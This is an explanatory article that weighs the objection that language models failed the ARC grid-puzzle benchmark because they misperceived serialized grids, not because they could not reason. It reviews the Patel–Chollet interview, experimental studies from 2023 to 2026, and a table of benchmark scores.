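# The perception and grid-format objection to ARC as evidence that language models cannot reason

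## The ARC benchmark and the June 2024 exchange between Patel and Chollet

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of small puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem rather than apply stored knowledge and practised skills. Most people find the puzzles easy, but large language models (LLMs) did badly on them until late 2024. Chollet took this as evidence that the models lacked fluid intelligence.

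Language models' failures on ARC could reflect poor perception rather than poor reasoning. A person sees the grid as a picture, while a language model usually receives it as a long string of digits, or as an image that it may misread. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this objection directly to Chollet in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

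Scores on ARC are no longer low. The *ARC-AGI-1* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, lists 75% and 87% for two runs of OpenAI's o3-preview model in December 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on a harder second version. What these gains mean depends partly on why the earlier models failed.

### One puzzle in two forms

A task in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has a few demonstrations (3.3 on average), each pairing an input grid with an output grid, and usually one test. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people normally see as colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, apply it to a new input, and build the answer from scratch, including its height and width. Only an exact match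 counts. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, partly because a solver might make mechanical errors while filling in the answer.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with 2-by-2 grids. The colours are arbitrary. A slash in the right-hand column marks the end of a row.

| | As a picture | As digits |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Black square with one blue cell, top left; becomes all blue | 1 0 / 0 0 → 1 1 / 1 1 |
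| Demonstration 2 | Black square with one yellow cell, bottom left; becomes all yellow | 0 0 / 4 0 → 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | Black square with one pink cell, bottom left; becomes all pink | 0 0 / 6 0 → 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | Black square with one light-blue cell, bottom right | 0 0 / 0 8 → ? |

The coloured cell fills the grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. The files store the digits in JSON, a common data format, which adds brackets around the rows and commas between the numbers.

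At this size the two forms are about equally easy, but on real tasks the digits are harder to work from. In *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), James Betker of OpenAI printed one task as a model receives it, with three demonstrations and a test. Each input has ten rows of nine digits, with a column of 5s down the middle. Someone who sees the colours can picture folding a sheet of paper along the central bar, so that the right half lands on the left. Someone given only the digits has to work out, from rows such as 0 0 0 4 5 4 4 0 0 becoming 0 0 4 4 and 0 0 0 2 5 2 6 0 0 becoming 0 0 6 2, that the four digits after the 5 are reversed and fill the zeros before it. Betker thought that clever programmers would probably manage this with enough time and that most people would not. He meant this as praise for o3, which had worked from the text. Even so, this task is relatively easy to solve from text,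 because each row of the output depends on a single row of the input.

### The arithmetic of serialization

Serialization means writing a two-dimensional grid as text, row by row. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried writing the cells as digits and as colour words, with a comma, a vertical bar or nothing between cells, and a line break after each row.

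A model processes text in units called tokens. Suppose that every cell takes one token and that one separator token follows it, with the line break serving as the separator at the end of a row. In a grid of width W, counting rows and columns from zero, the cell in row r and column c then sits at

position(r, c) = 2(rW + c).

When a grid is written out as text, a cell's right-hand neighbour is 2 tokens later. The cell directly below is 2W tokens later, where W is the grid's width, or 20 tokens at the median width of 10 and 60 at the maximum of 30. A horizontal line of five cells spans 8 tokens from first cell to last. In a grid 30 wide, the same line placed vertically spans 240 tokens, with other cells in between. Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a task and a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees, where the objects stay in one piece in one version of the text and are scattered in the other.

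A 30 by 30 grid takes 1,800 tokens, so the prompt for a task with three demonstrations at that size contains seven grids, or 12,600 tokens.

Distance between tokens need not be an obstacle in itself, because nearly all language models are transformers, which compare every token directly with every other. Chollet himself noted in October 2024, in a remark Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that a transformer treats its input as a set of tokens, and order comes in only through a label added to each token for its place in the sequence. The difficulty, if there is one, is that these labels give a place along a line, so the offset that means "directly below" depends on the grid's width, W, which varies between tasks and often between the input and output of one task. A model has to work out the width and apply it without error at every cell, whereas a person looking at the picture can see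 which cell is below which.

### From low scores to a missing ability

Chollet's inference runs roughly as follows.

1. ARC tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge: a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people have from early childhood.
2. People find the tasks easy.
3. Language models know far more than any person, and they fail.
4. Each task is new, so a memorized solution is no help, and nothing else about the tasks is hard. The models must therefore fail because they cannot put together a new solution on the spot, which is to say that they lack fluid intelligence.

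For the second step, Chollet told Patel that average people had scored about 85% and that a five-year-old could manage more than half. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on a later version, gives an average human solving time of about 30 seconds. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in AI, noted in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the 85% estimate came from parts of the training set, which is easier than the sets used for scoring.

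For the third, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives Chollet's own figures of zero for GPT-3, near zero for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. The choice of tasks matters here too, since Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve 81 of the 400 training tasks. Even with both corrections, people were far ahead of the models on all of these sets.

Chollet was most emphatic about what failure on ARC shows. In January 2025, in another remark that Willison recorded, he wrote that failing ARC-AGI-1 signifies "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". He had been more guarded in 2019, when he listed as one of the benchmark's weaknesses that nobody had yet established its validity, meaning how well its scores predict performance on anything else.

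The objection challenges the fourth step's assumption that nothing else about the tasks is hard. A wrong answer can arise in at least three ways. The solver may misread the grid, such as its size or the positions of its objects (a perception error). It may read the grid correctly but fail to find the rule (an induction error). Or it may find the rule but make a mistake in applying it or writing out the answer (an execution error). Only induction errors are direct evidence for Chollet's conclusion, and an all-or-nothing score does not distinguish them from other errors. The objection also weakens the comparison between people and models, because the people who found the tasks easy saw the grids in colour.

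Chollet's 2019 paper includes "object cohesion", the ability to parse a grid into objects by colour or by contact between cells, in its list of Core Knowledge. One could therefore argue that ARC is meant to test this ability, and that a model which lacks it has failed fairly. But the same paper recommends comparing the intelligence of two systems only if they start from sufficiently similar prior knowledge. Chollet assumed in the interview that language models meet this condition, saying "LLMs for sure possess such knowledge." If a model cannot find the objects in a string of digits, the condition is not met, and by Chollet's own standard the score is weak evidence of the model's intelligence.

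### What Patel asked and what Chollet answered

The exchange starts eight minutes into the recording and lasts about two and a half minutes. Patel introduced his point as "one contention". He said that models trained on the kind of data that teaches spatial reasoning were only just arriving, whereas humans had behind them billions of years of evolution in which their ancestors learned to handle physical space. He added that models at that time received an ARC puzzle as a JSON string of ones and zeros, and that a human given the same string would also struggle to understand the question. He said developers were about to release natively multimodal models, which are trained on images and text together from the start, and asked why these would not be much better at ARC as soon as they appeared.

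Chollet granted that this was "an empirical question" and guessed that the answer would come within a few months, but he gave reasons to expect no great change. A photograph flattened into a sequence of pixels is very hard to parse, he said, but ARC grids are small, use only ten symbols and are easy to flatten, and transformers are very good at processing sequences. He also argued that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on some ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them, so it has no real problem reading the input. In his view, the models fail because each task is unfamiliar.

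The remark about flattening is correct in that serialization with row breaks loses no information, so anyone can rebuild the grid from the text. It also fits Chollet's original conception, since the 2019 paper defines a grid in terms of symbols and treats colour as a way of displaying them. But a given model may still fail to recover the information. The fine-tuning argument bears on this more directly, and much depends on how far success on familiar tasks carries over to new ones.

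Patel was not a committed defender of the objection. Right after Chollet's answer, he said he was playing devil's advocate. Half a minute later, he said he had asked people who were bullish on LLMs why the models did so poorly on ARC, and had found their explanations "somewhat contrived". He also told a story that weakens the simplest form of the objection. A few nights earlier, friends of his who worked in machine learning had been sure that a language model could solve an ARC puzzle, but when they gave ChatGPT a screenshot of one, it missed the pattern. Near the end of the interview, he was still curious whether multimodal models would do much better.

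Some listeners thought Chollet had settled the point. The forum post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* repeated the fine-tuning argument without challenging it and agreed with Chollet on most of the wider dispute.

### Four objections under one name

"The models can't see the grids" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

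The most common complaint is that converting a grid to a line of text separates cells that were adjacent in a column, so a language model has to reconstruct shapes that a person can see. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar, who writes as anokas, repeated an analogy he had heard at a conference, that giving these tasks to a language model is like expecting humans to reason in four dimensions. He called the analogy reasonable but asked whether the fault was in the benchmark or the model, since one might expect a truly general intelligence to cope. If layout is the problem, models should do worse on large grids than on small ones, and worse on vertical objects than on horizontal ones, even when the rule is the same.

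Showing a model the grids as images can also cause errors. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, uses an image encoder to convert the picture into numbers that the language model can use, and a weak encoder can garble a grid before any reasoning starts. Within days of the interview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued this in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, where he called GPT-4o's vision "terrible on grids". He invited readers to try some ARC problems by reading the text alone, without drawing the grids. He did not think these difficulties fully excused GPT-4o's performance, however, and wrote that a smart human restricted to the text could still substantially outperform it by spending a lot of time on each problem.

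Patel's remark about evolution raises a different possibility, that models may lack spatial experience. If so, training on spatial data would help, while a cleaner text layout or a sharper image would not help much. This explanation is closer to Chollet's position than the complaints about format are, because it implies that a model with perfect input would still fail. But the model would fail because it lacked background knowledge that people acquire early, and Chollet's argument depends on models already having that knowledge.

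Finally, the model has to write out the answer. A 30 by 30 output takes 1,800 tokens, and one wrong cell or skipped row fails the whole task. If a model knows the rule and writes each cell correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would get a 90-cell grid entirely right about 91% of the time, but a 900-cell grid only about 41% of the time. This is an error of execution rather than perception, but it also comes from the grid format and gets worse as grids grow. A model that writes a short program to draw the output doesn't have to copy out hundreds of cells, but the program will still be wrong if the model misread the input.

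## The case that models failed to perceive the grids

If a model fails because it misreads the grids, its score should change when the presentation changes but the rule stays the same. Several researchers tested this between 2023 and 2025. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the results help explain the early low scores but don't describe current systems.

### Rotated grids and lists of objects

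Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 ARC tasks that should have been easy, since ARGA, a search program with only 15 built-in functions, had already solved them. GPT-4 received the grids as text and solved 13 tasks with the best prompt and 5 with the worst, which ran the digits together without separators. Its written reasoning was correct for only 3 of the 13 tasks it solved.

To test whether layout caused the failures, Xu and colleagues rotated tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects by 90 degrees. They also built 1D-ARC, a set of ARC-like tasks in which every grid is a single row, so each object stays in one piece in the text. Finally, they used ARGA to find the objects and gave GPT-4 a list of these objects and their attributes instead of the raw cells. The table shows how many tasks of each type GPT-4 solved, out of 50.

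| Task type | Grid as text | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Move, horizontal | 12 | 21 |
| Move, vertical | 0 | 20 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |
| 1D: move a block one cell | 33 | 50 |
| 1D: move a block three cells | 12 | 49 |
| 1D: move a block until it touches another | 11 | 37 |
| 1D: recolour blocks by size | 14 | 40 |
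| 1D: remove stray cells | 30 | 50 |

GPT-4's drop from 46 to 1 on the Fill tasks when they were rotated is the best single piece of evidence for the objection. Rotation does not change the rule, and GPT-4 had already shown that it could find and apply that rule. When GPT-4 received a list of objects instead of a grid, the difference between horizontal and vertical tasks nearly disappeared.

From text, GPT-4 solved 40% of the one-dimensional tasks across the five types in the table, compared with 26% of the 50 ARC tasks. It did better when it had no columns to reconstruct, but it still failed most of the one-dimensional tasks. Moving a block three cells was much harder for it than moving a block one cell, which suggests that it had trouble keeping count along a run of identical symbols. That would also be a perception or execution error, but flattening two dimensions into one would not have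 caused it.

The lists of objects helped less on ordinary ARC tasks. With them, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy tasks, up from 13, but still failed more than half. It solved 97 of the 400 training tasks, up from 81, and 45 of the 149 puzzles in Mini-ARC, which uses 5-by-5 grids, up from 35. Even these gains probably overstate the benefit of accurate perception. ARGA has several ways of dividing a grid into objects, and for each task Xu and colleagues used the one that ARGA judged best for generating the solution, which reveals something about the rule. GPT-4 could also describe the output instead of writing out every cell.

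### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per task

Greenblatt combined better descriptions of the grids with very many attempts. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he reported that the model could not read cell colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was "quite bad" at 8 by 8. About half of the original ARC tasks have grids larger than that, so a model relying on the images would often have been reasoning about a grid it had misread.

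Greenblatt therefore supplied text alongside the images. Where input and output had the same size, he labelled each cell with its colour and a spreadsheet-style location such as B3, and listed the locations of each colour, grouped into connected shapes. He also gave a version of each shape shifted to a common corner, so that GPT-4o could compare shapes regardless of position. Some prompts listed the cells that changed between input and output. GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 Python programs per task, each an attempt at the rule. Greenblatt ran them on the demonstrations, picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what those 12 had produced, and had it write about 3,000 revisions. He chose the final answers by a vote among the programs that reproduced the demonstrations.

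This scored 50% on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, with three answers allowed per task. ARC Prize gives 43% for a run with 2,048 programs per task. Greenblatt's breakdown shows where the 50% came from:

- With 1,024 programs per task, images and a plain text grid scored 25%. The richer text and new worked examples raised this to 30%.
- Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points.
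- Pooling about 5,000 programs from four prompts gave 37%.
- Revision raised the score from 37% to 50%.

The 3-point trend implies a score of roughly 9% with the best prompt and only eight programs per task, so most of the final result depended on sampling and revision. The re-encoding still helped considerably. Greenblatt estimated that the plain prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach 37%. But he changed the worked examples along with the encoding, so the figures do not isolate the effect of perception. Sampling may also have made up for poor perception, since each attempt gave the model another chance to read the grid correctly.

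JWS, who wrote the forum post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, argued in the comments that the intelligence in this system was mostly Greenblatt's, because he had designed the encodings, the prompts and the selection procedure. Greenblatt replied that performance would virtually vanish with a much weaker model, such as GPT-2 or GPT-3. Both points can be true. With help reading the grids, GPT-4o could write correct programs for some tasks, but it did so unreliably, and Greenblatt listed both poor vision and careless coding among the causes of its failures.

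### Success falls as grids grow

In December 2024 Bober-Irizar sorted ARC tasks by size, counting all the cells in a task's demonstrations. Language models were very good at the smallest tasks, even before o3. Earlier models struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Bigger tasks might need more reasoning, so he used human success rates to measure how hard the reasoning was, and found that these rates did not depend on size.

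The human data came from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,729 people online and covered all 800 public tasks, with about ten or twelve people attempting each one. With three attempts, people averaged 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks. Output grid size had effectively no correlation with success on the evaluation tasks (−0.02). On the training tasks the correlation was −0.16, so people did slightly worse on larger grids, but size accounted for less than 3% of the variation in success.

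People also had better tools for large grids. LeGris and colleagues gave participants an editor that let them copy the whole test input into the answer, recolour a connected area in one action and paste selections, while a language model had to write every cell. Some of the difference between people and models on large grids may therefore reflect the work of writing out an answer. Bober-Irizar noted that in several of its failures o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

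Bober-Irizar enlarged some tasks without changing their rules by duplicating every row and column, so that each cell became a 2-by-2 block. He started with 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded as solved by o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. On a fresh attempt at the original grids, the model solved 39 of the 57, but it solved only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged.

o1-mini had found all 39 rules at normal size, so a general inability to infer new rules from a few examples cannot explain the drop. Small slips could explain much of it. If every failure is a slip in reading or writing a cell, and the chance of a slip is the same at each cell, then the success rate on a grid with four times as many cells is the original rate raised to the fourth power. o1-mini succeeded in 39 of 57 fresh attempts, an original rate of 68%. The predicted rate on the larger grids is therefore 22%, or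 between 8 and 9 of the 39 tasks. This is a rough estimate, and tasks that o1-mini had already solved twice should have a somewhat higher starting rate. But it shows that the failures on the large versions are weak evidence about o1-mini's ability to find the rule, and that the test can't separate perception errors from execution errors.

Bober-Irizar also concluded that o3's score could have jumped even if its reasoning had improved only a little. Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model whose working limit rises from 512 cells to 4,096 can handle many more of them. On this account, ARC understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's gain. The enlargement test gives good support to the claim about earlier models. The claim about o3 is more speculative, because Bober-Irizar had no access to o3 and found o1 too expensive to test. Also, o3 could reason at length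 before answering, which may have improved its search for rules as well as its handling of long inputs.

The reply that a general intelligence should cope with larger grids has some merit. A person who understood the small puzzle would also solve the large one, because they could count the columns, label the cells or notice that each original cell is now a block of four. A model that solves only the small one has a real limitation, which would matter in any work involving long, exact inputs.

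However, the reply changes what the failure is evidence for. The enlarged tasks were no more novel than the originals, which o1-mini had solved. Its failures count against the claim that it was a general intelligence, but they do not show that it was unable to work out an unfamiliar rule, which Chollet's argument requires them to show. The reply also holds models to a standard that people meet with the help of a visual system suited to flat pictures.

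### Describing each image before reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning directly in vision-language models. In the ordinary set-up, the model sees all the images of a task and answers. In the two-stage version, a model first describes each image in words without seeing the others. A model then receives the descriptions along with the images and solves the task. The first stage cannot pass on the rule that links inputs to outputs, because it never compares an input with its output.

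They used three ARC-like sets instead of ARC itself. Mini-ARC asks for an output grid, as ARC does. Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and asks whether a new drawing fits. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up and asks what will happen with a new combination. GPT-4o did both stages on the first two sets, and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, did both on ACRE. The success rates rose as follows:

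- Mini-ARC: from 8.05% to 20.13%
- Bongard-LOGO: from 62% to 73%, where guessing would give about 50%
- ACRE: from 22% to 34.5%

When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for ACRE and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning, the score jumped to 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires once it had accurate descriptions of the pictures.

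Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They classified about 80% of the failures as perception errors. In the table, reasoning errors include both failing to find the rule and failing to apply it.

| Set and set-up | Tasks sampled | Failures | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
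| Mini-ARC, one stage | 50 | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 50 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 100 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 100 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, one stage | 50 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, two stages | 50 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o describing | 50 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A model that misreads a grid might still fail to find the rule if it read the grid correctly, so fixing perception could fix fewer than 80% of the failures. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors but exposed 8 more reasoning errors, so the total number of failures fell by only 7.

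Wang and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the errors involves some subjectivity. In their example of a perception error, a model wrongly says that a demonstration leaves all the 3s in place. The model may have misread the output, but it may instead have settled on a wrong rule and described the output to match, which would make it a reasoning error.

The additional text may also have helped in some way other than by improving perception. In the 2026 conference version, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model benefited from having two sources of input. With text alone, it scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO and 32% on ACRE, achieving most of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from the descriptions. But the Mini-ARC prompt asked for objects, shapes and patterns that would "help downstream reasoning models discover transformation rules", and choosing which features to mention is arguably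 part of finding the rule. The descriptions were not always accurate, either. The sample that Wang and colleagues print places a pair of coloured cells in the top row of a grid whose top row is empty.

The 2025 results came only from GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, which were both old by then. The conference version added stronger models, and their results gave the objection mixed support. When GPT-4o solved Mini-ARC tasks using Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of the grids, it scored 32.89%, close to the 34.22% Claude scored on its own. That suggests GPT-4o's main disadvantage was in perceiving the grids. With descriptions from OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o scored 31.54%, but o1 alone scored 52.03%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mini-ARC was in o1's training data, since o1 does worse than Claude on ARC itself. A simpler explanation may be that o1, which was trained to reason at length, was better at reasoning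 than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o left about 80% of Mini-ARC unsolved when it wrote its own descriptions, and about two thirds when a stronger model wrote them. GPT-4 failed 70% of the same 5-by-5 puzzles even when it had the exact digits and ARGA's list of objects. Poor perception lowered these models' scores considerably, but on grids of 25 cells it is unlikely to explain all of their failures.

### Would people fail on strings of digits?

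Patel, Greenblatt and Wang and colleagues all say that people would struggle with ARC if they had to work from the digits. The claim is plausible, but for now it rests on intuition, because none of them reports an experiment. Wang and colleagues print one task both as digits and as coloured grids and leave readers to judge. The participants in H-ARC all worked with coloured grids, so that study doesn't test the claim either.

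In the comments on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, one commenter asked whether it would be wrong to make people take the test from the JSON alone, with no visual aid. Another answered that models can describe an input grid correctly but "just don't get the pattern". The first replied that a moderately skilled person could also turn the JSON into a description, and that this is very different from seeing the pattern. The same commenter guessed that people who could not draw the grids would do significantly worse, and that any who did well would be picturing them. The second commenter pointed out that ChatGPT could draw the grid in Python and still made no progress, but later conceded that GPT-4o "wasn't perfect" at visualizing further examples. JWS brought up highly rated blind chess players, who suggest that people can do demanding spatial work without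 sight.

An easy experiment would be to give people the grids as digits, forbid drawing, allow plenty of time, and compare their scores with those of people who saw the colours. A large drop would show that the usual comparison between people and models is unfair, and that failure on the text does not imply an inability to reason, though it would not show that the models could reason. The comparison would also be imperfect because a person reading digits has to hold most of the grid in memory and has little practice with the format, whereas a language model has the whole text available at every step and has trained on enormous amounts of text.

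## The case that models failed because the tasks were new

The early models lost many points by misreading grids, but Chollet's explanation requires only that models fail on new tasks even when they can read the input well enough. The best evidence for it would come from a test that kept the form of the input the same and changed only how familiar the task was. Chollet's arguments about fine-tuning, test-time training and a simple cipher come close to providing this evidence, and o3's later success suggests a further argument.

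### Fine-tuned models can read the grids

A model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them, as Chollet told Patel. To do so, it must extract the right cells from a string of digits, so a transformer can learn to read serialized grids. This rebuts the claim that flattening a grid makes it unreadable.

Results from fine-tuned models are a weaker answer to the claim that GPT-4 or GPT-4o misread the grids, because fine-tuning may teach a model the format along with the rules. Cole and Osman (2025) describe this effect in their own system in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. An early version of that system won a 2023 ARC competition. They write that training on ARC-like puzzles teaches a model even that each example consists of an input grid and an output grid. Without that training, the model would spend much of its processing working out the set-up.

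A better test for Chollet's purposes is to train a model on the format at length and then give it new tasks. Cole and Osman did roughly this with LongT5, a text model that received each task as digits, with a space between rows. After extensive training on ARC-like puzzles, many of them generated by programs, it solved only 5% of 100 private tasks in a single direct pass, so long practice with the format was not enough. But the model was small (Patel put it at 240 million parameters), and Cole and Osman note that it sometimes found the right transformation but got a pixel or two wrong.

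Cole and Osman also found a possible problem with left-to-right processing, which most language models use. While these models process an input grid, they cannot yet take account of the output grid that follows. LongT5, whose encoder has no such restriction, did substantially better than left-to-right models of similar size. Cole and Osman could not rule out other differences between the architectures, but they thought the processing order was the likely cause. If so, most language models had a disadvantage on ARC that was unrelated to the novelty of the tasks.

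### What test-time training adds

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights using the demonstrations from the task it is about to solve. Cole and Osman's version treats one demonstration as a test, since its answer is known. It makes many variants of the resulting smaller puzzle by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids and reordering the demonstrations. The model trains briefly on the variants and then attempts the real test.

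Chollet told Patel that test-time training was what made Cole's system work. Patel had given the system's score as 35%, and Chollet said that without it the system would get 1–2%. Cole and Osman's published figures show a smaller difference. The middle column of the table adds voting, in which the model solves rotated and flipped copies of the task, returns each answer to the original orientation and picks the most common one.

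| Model | Direct answer | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LongT5, about 10% of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base LongT5, all the training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large LongT5, about 10% of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

A later version, with more ARC training and other improvements, reached 58%.

Voting across copies of each puzzle in different layouts raised the base model's score from 5% to 13% without changing its weights. The model must therefore have been able to solve some tasks in one orientation that it failed in another. The perception objection predicts this, and GPT-4's performance similarly fell sharply when Xu and colleagues rotated its tasks. However, voting also cancels out other random errors, and the voting runs, unlike the direct runs, used a search over several candidate answers.

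Test-time training then raised the score from 13% to 39%. The model had already seen many grids in this format, so general unfamiliarity with strings of digits is a poor explanation for the gain. The model was missing something specific to each task, as Chollet argued.

The model may have been missing more than the rule. Cole and Osman describe a puzzle in which the answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A solver who first guesses that the answer is the thinnest line will focus on thickness, overlook the crossings, and have to look at the grids again. They think test-time training lets the model reprocess the grids using the right features, and also reduces slips in writing the answer. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, likewise report large gains from training on a task's own examples, and they use transformed versions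 of the tasks at every stage, including when choosing the final answer.

To measure how much of the failure comes from misreading or miswriting grids and how much from missing the rule, one could first train the model on puzzles with similar grids and objects but different rules. Any gain would come from better reading or writing. If training on the task's own demonstrations then produced a further gain, that would be better evidence that the model had been missing the rule. This would not separate the two causes completely, because what counts as an object in an ARC task often depends on the rule.

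### The Caesar cipher

Chollet also gave an example that doesn't involve a grid, the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cat" becomes "fdw". Chollet said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at an arbitrary number such as nine. Someone who knows the general method can apply it to any shift, so he concluded that the models had memorized particular cases.

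He was right that models did better on common shifts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had already used these ciphers to study how the frequency of a task affects language models. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. When it answered directly, it scored zero on most of them. When it worked letter by letter, it averaged 32%, and its accuracy jumped at a shift of 13. Memorization is the natural explanation for the jump, because that shift requires the most counting but is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

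The other results fit Chollet's account less well. Apart from the jump at 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, where the shift is the same as one step in the other direction. A general method with some chance of error at each step would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that memorized cases would.

GPT-4 was also almost perfect at every shift when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers. The arithmetic was the same, so much of the difficulty lay in handling letters. Chollet's example without a grid therefore had a format problem too. But the prompt included the formula, so the result shows that GPT-4 could apply a general method, not that it could devise one.

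*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a similar mismatch in GPT-4o. On English words, with the best prompt, it scored 82% at a shift of 3, 40% at 6 and 34% at 9. Yet the letter-conversion tables and code it wrote were correct whatever the shift. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorized both. Even so, a program that works for any shift is the generalized algorithm that Chollet said models did not have. GPT-4o had the algorithm but made execution errors when it applied the shift itself.

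Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, narrowed the difference without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared a shift of 13 with a shift of 12 in OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did about equally well on both when the hidden message was ordinary text, but worse on 12 when the message was improbable. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode two nonsense words with a shift of 3, and it failed every time. In four of the five answers, it only swapped two neighbouring letters. A shift of 3 is the classic case, so the novelty of the shift can't explain those errors. These tests are too old to describe current models.

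The cipher also differs from ARC in that its prompt gives the rule, so it does not test whether a model can infer one. Failure at a shift of nine shows that a model struggles to apply a known method in a less familiar case.

### o3 and the unchanged text format

GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 tasks it had not made public. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) confirms that the preview accepted only text. GPT-4o could also take images, yet it scored far lower. If the text format had been the barrier, a text-only model should not have scored so high.

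Consistent with Chollet's position, ARC Prize concluded that earlier models could retrieve stored solutions but could not combine known pieces into a new one, whereas o3 could combine them. It guessed that o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, though OpenAI had not published the details.

The result refutes the claim that text cannot convey an ARC grid to a language model. It is weaker evidence about why GPT-4o failed, because written reasoning can also repair a misread grid. A model that reasons at length can copy out a row, count the columns, check a doubtful cell and start again, which a model that answers directly cannot do. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from later models. Claude Opus 4.5 set out to verify the point at row 9, column 15, and QwQ-32B broke off a theory about duplicated rows to look again at the third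 row of the output.

Long reasoning therefore improves both the search for a rule and the reading of the grid, and a higher score does not show which mattered more. Heavy sampling may also have made up for some misreading, as in Greenblatt's experiment. The result is compatible with Bober-Irizar's suggestion that o3's main advance was in handling larger grids.

According to OpenAI, the preview had also been trained on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not directly trained on ARC, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. It was a different model and used less computing power per task, so the drop from the preview's score doesn't measure the effect of ARC training. But 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's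 score, so a large gain was possible without direct training on the benchmark.

The released o3 also provides better evidence for Chollet than the preview does. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same grid format but more complex rules. It can solve half of ARC-AGI-1 from text, so it can evidently read many grids, and the format alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Comparing tasks matched for grid size would give a firmer answer, but it would not show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty, since the tasks in both sets were meant to be new and those in ARC-AGI-2 are also more complex.

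### Current scores and the models that still fail

Both sets are now close to solved. The 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | — |
| April 2025 | o3, medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

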